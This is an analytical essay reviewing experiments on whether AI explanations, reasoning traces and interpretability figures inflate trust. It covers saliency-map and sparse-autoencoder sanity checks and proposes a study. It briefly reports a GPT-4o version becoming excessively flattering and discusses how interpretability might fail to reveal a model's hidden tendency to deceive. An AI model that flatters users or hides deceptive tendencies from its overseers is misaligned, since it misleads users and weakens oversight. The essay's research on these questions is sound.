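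The extra material was relevant to the task. A participant guessing whether a candidate had passed could reasonably look at how similar candidates had done. A figure of 93.7% also sounds like a good reason to follow a model, unless the reader knows that nearly everyone passes. Higher agreement was therefore partly a sensible response to incomplete evidence, but nothing participants saw justified calling the model unbiased.

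The experiment can't show that pictures caused the effect, because the full version added text, numbers and charts together. It also can't show whether these additions persuaded readers or distracted them, because race and gender were two items on a short page in the baseline version, so readers had less to look at before noticing them.

Correll's team deliberately gave no group an explanation that revealed the model's rule. Research on biased models suggests that such an explanation would have lowered trust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), the better people understood a model from its charts, the more bias they saw in it and the less they trusted it. Changing the charts' design produced the same result, so the link was causal.

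### A picture of a model's internal activations

Only one of these experiments used a picture derived from the inside of an AI model, the nearest equivalent to a brain image. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the instructions that set its character. Before chatting with it, 42 of them saw a chart of the personality the prompt was likely to produce, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the personality traits.

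The chart's scores came from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. For each trait, such as empathy, the researchers had the model answer questions under opposite instructions. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers **b** that represents the direction in which activations move as the trait gets stronger. If **a** is the list of activations at the end of a new prompt, the prompt's score is

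*s* = (**a** · **b**) / ‖**b**‖,

which measures how far **a** extends in that direction. The interface rescaled the scores and drew them as coloured wedges around a circle, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

After chatting, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more than people who had not (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale, *p* = 0.042, *d* = 0.46). But they were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour, rewrote their prompts no more often, and ended up with similar chatbots. They still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and were keen to use it again.

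The rise in trust is uncertain. People also rated their trust before anyone had seen the chart, and the group that would later see it already scored higher (*d* ≈ 0.3). This difference was not significant, but it could account for more than half of the later one. The change in trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.44). Trust after the chat was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of the questionnaire answers.

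Even if the chart did raise trust, it contained relevant information. When the researchers had another model write prompts with a trait at five strengths, the scores followed those strengths closely for empathy and toxicity, moderately for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and poorly for hallucination (making things up). The charts showed no sign of toxicity, which could reasonably reassure someone designing a chatbot for people in distress.

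Other parts of the chart should have had the opposite effect. Before seeing it, participants expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the activation scores indicated, so the chart gave many of them good reason to trust the chatbot less or rewrite the prompt. One participant did notice that the chart showed honesty as a low priority, although the prompt had asked for it, and the chatbot then gave false information.

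Karny and colleagues compared these participants' expectations with the scores, not with what the chatbots said, so the participants may not have been wrong about their chatbots. The researchers asked for predictions only before people saw the chart, so the experiment measured confidence in predicting the chatbot but not whether the chart improved the predictions. A third group that saw a chart from somebody else's chatbot would have shown whether any gain in trust depended on the information in the chart or only on seeing one.

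### Adding words to charts

The neuroscience experiments mostly added material to text. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) instead added text to pictures. Its 128 participants saw seven charts of the kind specialists use to explain a model, including a heat map marking a suspected defect on a circuit board. They saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside an explanation written by a language model. With the text, agreement that "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

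These explanations described the charts in front of the reader, so the gains may have been justified. Truss and colleagues did not test what participants had understood, and they accept that the text may have created only an illusion of understanding. The time people spent is one reason to suspect that it did. Each explanation had six parts, but the median time on a page rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, so many participants can't have read much of the text. In an earlier sample of 63 people, the time nearly doubled, but the gains were only slightly larger.

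The text also did more than interpret the charts, because the researchers had told the language model to present each chart as a decision-support tool and to mention any improvements in accuracy. The explanation of the circuit board stated that such heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That improvement is a legitimate reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the model works. The circuit board chart was one of the two that gained the most trust.

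The explanations increased felt understanding more for people who saw the charts alone first than for people who saw the explanations first. Similarly, in Schweitzer's fifth experiment, a brain image helped only after people had seen a summary without one. Learning may also have contributed to the order effect in the chart study, since people who had read the explanations first could remember them when they later saw the charts alone.

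There is also little evidence that people trust an explanation more because it is a picture. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of 213 people, explanations increased trust in a system whether they were visual displays, sets of rules or ordinary language. Trust did not differ significantly between the three formats (*p* = 0.26). But all the explanations were real, so the experiment doesn't show whether an uninformative picture is more persuasive than an uninformative sentence.

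### A placebo test with AI raters

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included the placebo condition that most of these studies lacked, but it used two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as raters instead of people. The same models had also written the explanations. The results are direct evidence about AI systems that judge other AI systems, but only weak evidence about how people might respond.

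The explanations were for a model that predicted a household's weekly electricity use. The raters saw each prediction, its inputs, the contribution of each input and the model's general accuracy. They then estimated whether the prediction was off by less than 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, or more than 30%. In one condition they also read an explanation of the prediction, and in another they read an explanation written for a different week. Each request contained only one version, so the raters could not compare them.

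| Explanation | Share of correct estimates | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| From another week | 0.458 | 3.90 |

Neither real nor placebo explanations significantly improved accuracy. Confidence was higher with both, though only the increase from real explanations was clearly significant (*p* = 0.002, against *p* = 0.051 for the placebo). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. Their data are compatible with that conclusion but do not establish it. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.12), but the placebo result was borderline, so the content may have mattered.

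The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of whether the explanations were good. Of the 60 weeks in the test, 29 had an error between 5 and 15%, so a rater who always chose that answer would have been right 48.3% of the time, slightly more often than the raters were in any condition. An explanation of how a model reached its prediction doesn't show how much the household went on to use, so the raters may have lacked the information they needed.

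The placebo also differs from irrelevant neuroscience, which didn't contradict the rest of the explanation. The placebo text described another week's prediction and inputs, while the raters could see the correct ones. A careful rater could have noticed the mismatch and become less confident.

In another of the team's experiments, accurate explanations had a more harmful effect. The researchers altered the readings for earlier weeks so that the model's predictions became unreliable, and asked raters whether to rely on the predictions. The raters recognised 30% of the unreliable predictions without an explanation and only 15% with one. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the false readings, and this apparently made the predictions look reasonable.

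### Reasoning traces and wrong answers

Many language models now write out a chain of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but earlier research has found that this record can be inaccurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces help people recognise wrong answers or only persuade them to accept whatever answer the model gives.

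Their 125 participants had finished high school and judged answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw only one kind of explanation.

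| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

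Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, but their figures show a weaker effect. Traces increased the acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left the acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to that group's limited knowledge of the subject, but the other groups came from the same population.

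The argument for the answer fits their conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. But each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error on the difference is at least 14 points either way. The same uncertainty applies to the apparent advantage of showing arguments on both sides, the only kind of explanation that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. The rise in acceptance of right answers with a trace is just large enough to be hard to dismiss as chance.

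The traces were relevant because they contained the model's working, and a reader with some knowledge of physics could find a mistake in it or see that a step was sound. Some of the extra trust was therefore warranted, and people who saw traces made more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer.

How helpful participants found an explanation was a poor guide to how informative it was. They said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. They said the same of the one-sided argument in 83.0% of cases, even though a different model had written it afterwards without access to how the answer arose. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were right, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

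### How the results compare with the neuroscience experiments

The table sets out how far each experiment resembles those on irrelevant neuroscience.

| Study | Added material | Was it relevant? | Form | Could people compare? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | Empty reasons | Barely | Text | No | Trust, felt understanding, choices |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Restated answers | No | Text | No | Satisfaction, test performance |
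| Correll and colleagues | Accuracy figures, charts, similar cases | To the task, not to fairness | Both | No | Agreement, trust, satisfaction |
| Karny and colleagues | Chart of activation scores | Yes | Picture | No | Trust, confidence in predicting |
| Truss and colleagues | Text beside charts | Yes | Text | Yes | Felt understanding, trust |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Explanation of another case | No | Text | No, and raters were AI models | Accuracy, confidence |
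| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning traces, arguments | Yes | Text | No | Accuracy, helpfulness |

Both lines of research found that people's opinion of an explanation can differ from what they learn from it. Ikeda's participants felt they understood more without learning more, and Shymanski's participants liked an agent that taught them nothing.

Irrelevant neuroscience had affected agreement much less than satisfaction, but Correll's extra material changed both by similar amounts. Both effects were large, even though participants couldn't compare versions. Chance probably exaggerated them, but the tasks also differed. Readers of "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals" could draw on what they already believed about lie detection, whereas Correll's participants had to predict a stranger's exam result with little to go on besides the page. Some of the extra material was also evidence about that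 result, while a picture of a brain was no evidence for the BBC article's claim.

None of the AI experiments compared the same claim with and without a meaningless picture, which is the central comparison in the brain-image research. Karny's chart contained real information, and Correll's charts were shown with text and numbers. As with neuroscience, the best evidence for a placebo effect in people comes from written reasons, and the study with the largest such effect had ten people in each group. Almost all the human participants were laypeople, so the results may not hold for professionals who use interpretability tools.

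A rise in trust is also harder to interpret with AI systems. Irrelevant neuroscience gives readers no reason to be more satisfied with an explanation, but a person who trusts an AI system more after learning its accuracy, seeing its working or finding no sign of toxicity may have a good reason. To count the increase as a mistake, an experimenter has to know how reliable the system is and check whether trust rises as much for bad advice as for good. Palod's team did this by setting the number of wrong answers, and Correll's by building a deliberately unfair model. Karny's and Truss's teams measured only how much people trusted the system, so their results can't show whether that trust was misplaced.

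## Whether the record applies to interpretability research

Interpretability researchers sometimes compare their own work to brain imaging. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that an "MRI for AI" might be five to ten years away, as AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts. The comparison suggests a worry. If pictures of brains can make weak claims convincing, then pictures of the inside of an AI model might do the same. This argument by analogy depends on four claims:

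- Interpretability figures often add nothing to the argument for a paper's conclusion.
- Such figures make readers more likely to believe the conclusion.
- Expertise does not protect the people who read these papers.
- Later tests do not correct the mistake.

None of the four holds without qualification, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

### Figures that are evidence

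McCabe and Castel's brain images mostly showed what the articles had already said in words, but many interpretability figures are the main presentation of a result. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of an input that most affected a model's output, and a paper may contain no other record of which parts those were. A circuit diagram shows which internal components contribute to a behaviour and how they connect. So a reader who finds a claim more believable with such a figure may be responding to the evidence it contains.

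The figure may still support a weaker claim than the paper makes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the kind of causal evidence they need. Its main example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
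| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new attacks |
| For one harmful answer, a known change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that case | It would work for other requests |

A diagram with the layer highlighted could look the same in all three cases. If the researchers have shown only that refusal can be read from the layer, the diagram adds no evidence that the layer produces refusal. Reverse inference from a brain scan has a similar weakness, because the activity is real but is weak evidence of a particular mental process. Joshi and colleagues consider such mismatches between evidence and claim a recurring problem in interpretability research.

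Some studies locate a component that matters without specifying what it does. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn that such incomplete explanations can create a false sense of understanding. One of their examples is research on how language models recall facts, where a later study found that knowing which layers carry a fact did not ensure a successful edit. The frontal lobe circuits in the curse-of-knowledge item were uninformative for much the same reason. But Vilas's team took the warning from the philosophy of science and did not test it on readers.

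Two experiments measured how much information people get from feature visualisations, which are artificial images designed to activate one unit of an image-recognition network as strongly as possible. Software usually starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. The results can look strikingly like an eye or a dog's face, and researchers have used them as pictures of what the unit detects.

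Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two new photographs would strongly activate a unit. In the first experiment, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when guided by feature visualisations and 92% of the time when guided by ordinary photographs that also activated the unit. With no guide, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking.

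The next year, the same group set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They covered part of a photograph with a square patch in one of two places and asked 323 online workers which version would activate the unit more. Each worker saw only one type of guide. People were right 60% of the time with no guide and about 67% with feature visualisations, a gain with a margin of error of about five points. Photographs and other alternatives worked just as well as the visualisations.

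People who saw feature visualisations made better predictions, so the visualisations are not placebos. But although they look like a view inside the network, they helped people no more than plain photographs did. Both experiments used Inception V1, a network from the mid-2010s, so the results may not carry over to the figures in current papers.

A recent version of the prediction test uses an AI model in place of people. It tests explanations of the "features" found by sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break a larger model's activations into many separate parts, ideally each with one recognisable meaning. *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026) describes a benchmark in which GPT-5.6-Terra is given an explanation of a feature, as images or as text, and predicts which of two pictures activates the feature more. The benchmark uses 5,000 pairs for each combination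 of dataset and model. Such a test can show with little effort whether a figure is informative, but not whether it persuades human readers.

None of these works counted how many published figures add nothing to the argument. It is plausible that figures often add nothing when they illustrate a stronger conclusion than the evidence allows, but doubtful that this is true of figures that report the result.

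### Whether the figures raise belief

The brain-image experiments give little reason to expect a large effect on belief. Adding an image to the BBC article barely changed how much readers agreed with its conclusion, and in the 2023 meta-analysis, irrelevant neuroscience affected agreement much less than it affected satisfaction or readers' sense of understanding. If interpretability figures work the same way, a decorative circuit diagram would make a paper more satisfying to read but leave most readers' opinions of its conclusion unchanged.

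The effect on belief could be larger for AI models, because almost no reader already has an opinion about what, say, the seventeenth layer of a new model does. The large effects in the "Trust Junk" experiment fit this idea, although the added material included real evidence. The chart of a chatbot's activations, which was closer to a brain image, had an uncertain effect on trust.

Borowski's experiment also measured how confident people were. When they answered correctly, they were highly confident more often with photographs than with feature visualisations, and they answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. So feature visualisations, which look more mechanistic, did not make people more confident than photographs, which were more informative. This comparison covers only correct answers, and it measures people's confidence in their own predictions. Someone could be unsure which photograph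 a unit prefers and still believe a paper's claim that the unit detects dogs.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of professionals, reports that data scientists trusted such figures too much. It examined how they use two tools that plot how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. InterpretML produces a model simple enough for its parts to be plotted directly, while SHAP calculates importance scores for a more complicated model after training.

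The team first watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The exercise included six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so the plot of age against income spiked at 38. Only four participants questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems, but they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

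In a follow-up survey, 197 data scientists saw either normal plots or plots in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared to be the most important. People who saw the manipulated plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but just as likely to call it ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness above the midpoint. Depending on the plot, between 2% and 6% of participants accurately described what the score axis showed, and about half misunderstood it completely.

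Kaur and colleagues conclude that the existence of the plots sometimes led to excessive trust. Some participants' comments are convincing examples. One wrote in a survey answer that the plots were comprehensive and therefore easy to judge by. But every participant saw plots, so the study can't show whether people would have trusted the model less without them. Some participants based their ratings on the model's performance figures or their own experience instead of the plots.

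The manipulated plots are the closest thing in the study to a placebo, and their effect on confidence is evidence against the idea that any plot will convince people. The unchanged readiness ratings are weaker evidence for that idea, because with about 100 people seeing each kind of plot, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true *d* was at least 0.4.

### Whether expertise protects researchers

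The evidence that experts resist irrelevant neuroscience comes from small groups. Their resistance also seems limited to their own field, judging by a 2019 experiment in which Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested scientists and philosophers.

Interpretability researchers' knowledge of their own field should help them resist irrelevant figures. But the field includes many methods, and a specialist in the circuits of language models may know little about saliency maps for medical images. Readers also need to know that a figure is irrelevant before they can discount it. A neuroscientist can see at once that mentioning the frontal lobes doesn't explain the curse of knowledge, but before 2018 even specialists had little way of knowing that some popular saliency maps barely depended on what the model had learned.

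In Kaur's survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and rated the model less ready. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, but the correlation was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. These analyses were exploratory and concern people who use interpretability tools. The researchers who develop the tools might be more careful, or more attached to them.

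Borowski's second experiment, which tested how much people learn from feature visualisations, found no significant difference in accuracy between laypeople and people who knew image-recognition networks (*p* = 0.44). With 23 participants, it could have missed a considerable advantage from expertise. The task also required only matching visual patterns, which someone can do well without being able to judge whether a paper's conclusion follows from its figures.

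### Tests with random networks

A simple way to check an interpretability method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this with several saliency-map methods by replacing the trained weights of image-recognition networks with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down. If a map shows what the network has learned, it should change substantially when the weights are replaced.

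Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, even after the researchers had randomised the whole network. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The Guided Backprop maps for these networks still highlighted plausible parts of the image and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

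Other methods gave maps that changed in ways the eye could easily miss. A toy model with two inputs shows why. Suppose its output is

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

The gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each input, is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it depends only on the weights. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives (*w*₁*x*₁, *w*₂*x*₂). If *x*₂ is a black pixel (value 0), its score is 0 whatever the weights are. A map of a white digit on a black background will therefore show the shape of the digit even when the weights are random. In the real networks, the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped matching the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

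Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst relying on visual inspection could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. The inference is reasonable because the maps look similar, but they measured the similarity with statistics and did not ask analysts to judge the maps. Dumit's study of brain images did not test viewers' judgments either.

The experiment is still good evidence that tests can correct a mistake, though slowly. Guided Backprop had been in use since 2014, and other researchers had already included it in a system for analysing ultrasound images.

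More recent work has found something similar with sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features even in language models with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder, either the directions that represent its features or the pattern in which they activate. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also scored within 0.03 of the trained ones on two other standard tests, and did slightly better on one of them.

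This shows that a high score on these tests is poor evidence of a meaningful feature. Trained autoencoders may still find something real, because the partly random versions could still learn whatever the researchers had not fixed. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common measures of interpretability for autoencoders trained on image models. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a score that the team had checked against human judgement. Researchers who pick different measures may therefore reach different conclusions.

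Experiments that change the model are a stronger test, but they can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the song recovers. The immediate disruption partly reflects a shock to the rest of the circuit. Similarly, when researchers disable one component of a language model, later components sometimes take over part of its work. The size of the effect then depends on both what the disabled component normally does and how the rest of the model responds.

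### False findings and overrated findings

The best-known cautionary tale about brain imaging concerns a statistical error, not the persuasiveness of pictures. In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without a correction for the number of tests, found voxels in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs.

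*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to AI. It uses "dead salmon" only for an analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In one demonstration, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, an older language model, with random weights. They looked for activity that correlated with whether a review was positive, and found some. On average, 5% of such tests on pure noise would find a correlation by chance, and correcting for multiple tests would remove most or all of these correlations.

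A simple classifier trained on the same activations was a harder case, because it really could predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive. A random network still passes on information about the words in a sentence, and those words reveal something about the reviewer's opinion. The classifier's success therefore did not show that the network had learned anything about opinions. Results like this should be compared with those from a random network rather than with chance.

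The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and on several randomised copies. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all 20 randomised copies, the *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This catches many false findings. But several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, and comparing it with random networks won't show which is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of two research teams that explained how a model performed the same algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they contradicted each other.

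The seductive allure effect is an error in readers' judgment, and it can occur independently of errors in the research. Someone who believes that a Guided Backprop map shows what the network learned may be trusting a published method, and might have believed the same claim in plain text. Another reader may place too much confidence in a correct result because the diagram is attractive. Tests on random networks can expose a false finding but not the diagram's influence on readers. To detect that influence, an experimenter has to vary the figure, keep the claim and the evidence the same, and measure what readers believe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly leaves studies of what people understand outside its framework.

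Interpretability researchers have produced much evidence about false findings but very little about overrated ones. The two may be connected, since a picture that looks right could discourage researchers from checking the method. But if a method goes untested for a long time, the picture isn't necessarily the reason, because designing a good test also takes time.

### How far the field corrects itself

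Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and prominent critic of the field, takes a much harsher view in the AI Frontiers commentary. He argues that new findings have repeatedly caused short-term excitement but that none has held up over time. Saliency maps, for instance, produced compelling images, but some looked similar for trained and random networks. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset.

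His examples are mixed evidence on the narrower question of whether pictures mislead the field. They show that attractive results can be wrong, but also that researchers found and published the errors. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They would have had less reason to do that if the field judged its methods by their pictures.

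The commentary also overstates two of the failures. It presents the problem with random weights as applying to saliency maps in general, but two of the methods Adebayo's team tested passed. It illustrates its doubts about feature visualisations with an image from Borowski's paper, but participants in that study predicted a unit's response far better with the visualisations than without any guide.

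In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Potts defends the field and recommends judging it claim by claim. He points to findings that helped people build better models. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method of tracing a network's outputs back to its inputs that led them to a record-setting image classifier. Practical use is a valuable check on an explanation because a model's accuracy on new images does not depend on how convincing a figure looks. The check is still imperfect, since researchers can make a successful change for the wrong reason.

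Potts conceded in August 2025 that he had no comparable success story for AI safety. When a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and as far as the public knew, nobody had found it earlier by analysing the model's internals. The lack of a safety example matters for the argument by analogy because safety claims are often harder to check than claims about performance. If a diagram persuades readers that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, there may be no benchmark that soon proves them wrong. Later tests are therefore more likely to correct errors about performance than errors about safety, which could do the most harm.

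### The missing experiment

The direct way to test whether figures raise belief is to show interpretability researchers the same claim with and without an uninformative diagram. Half the claims should be sound and half flawed. A flawed claim might say that a circuit produces refusals when the evidence shows only that its activity predicts them. The text should contain everything a specialist needs to spot the flaw. Otherwise the experiment would have the same weakness as McCabe and Castel's television article.

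The diagram has to look real without adding evidence, and existing software could produce it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), for example, describes a toolkit that draws circuits as networks of nodes whose size and colour show their importance. If the text already lists the components, their connections and their importance scores, the diagram repeats that information.

A diagram can still make the same facts easier to understand, which would be a good reason to find a claim more convincing. A third group should therefore see the information in a table, and all participants should answer a few factual questions about the evidence. If people who see the diagram agree more with flawed claims but do no better on the questions, their greater agreement is hard to justify.

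The main question should be how much readers agree with the conclusion. Separate questions should cover how satisfying they find the explanation and how well they think they understand it, because irrelevant neuroscience affected those ratings more than agreement.

Such an experiment needs many people. If each person rates one claim, an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d* at the 5% level requires about

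*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people per group. That is about 390 for an effect of 0.2 and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1, which is close to what brain images achieved. With three groups, the larger version would need more than 4,700 researchers. Kaur's team, which advertised on social media and offered $20 gift cards, ended up with 197 usable responses from a much broader profession.

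The experiment would be more practical if each person rated several claims. Suppose each person rates three sound and three flawed claims, and one person's ratings of any two claims correlate at 0.3. Averaging the six ratings reduces noise, so the experiment would need only about 165 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 on a single rating, and about 650 to detect one of 0.1. With about 185 per group, it could also detect a diagram effect that was 0.2 larger for flawed claims than for sound ones. Each person should see only one format, because readers who can compare formats may respond to the contrast. Using several claims also reduces the influence of an odd result from a single item, such as the one for the curse of knowledge item in Göttingen.

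The sample size would determine what a null result means. If the study with 165 people per group found no difference at all, the 95% interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.14, which includes the small effect that brain images had on agreement with the BBC article. With 650 per group, the interval would narrow to about ±0.07 and exclude that effect.
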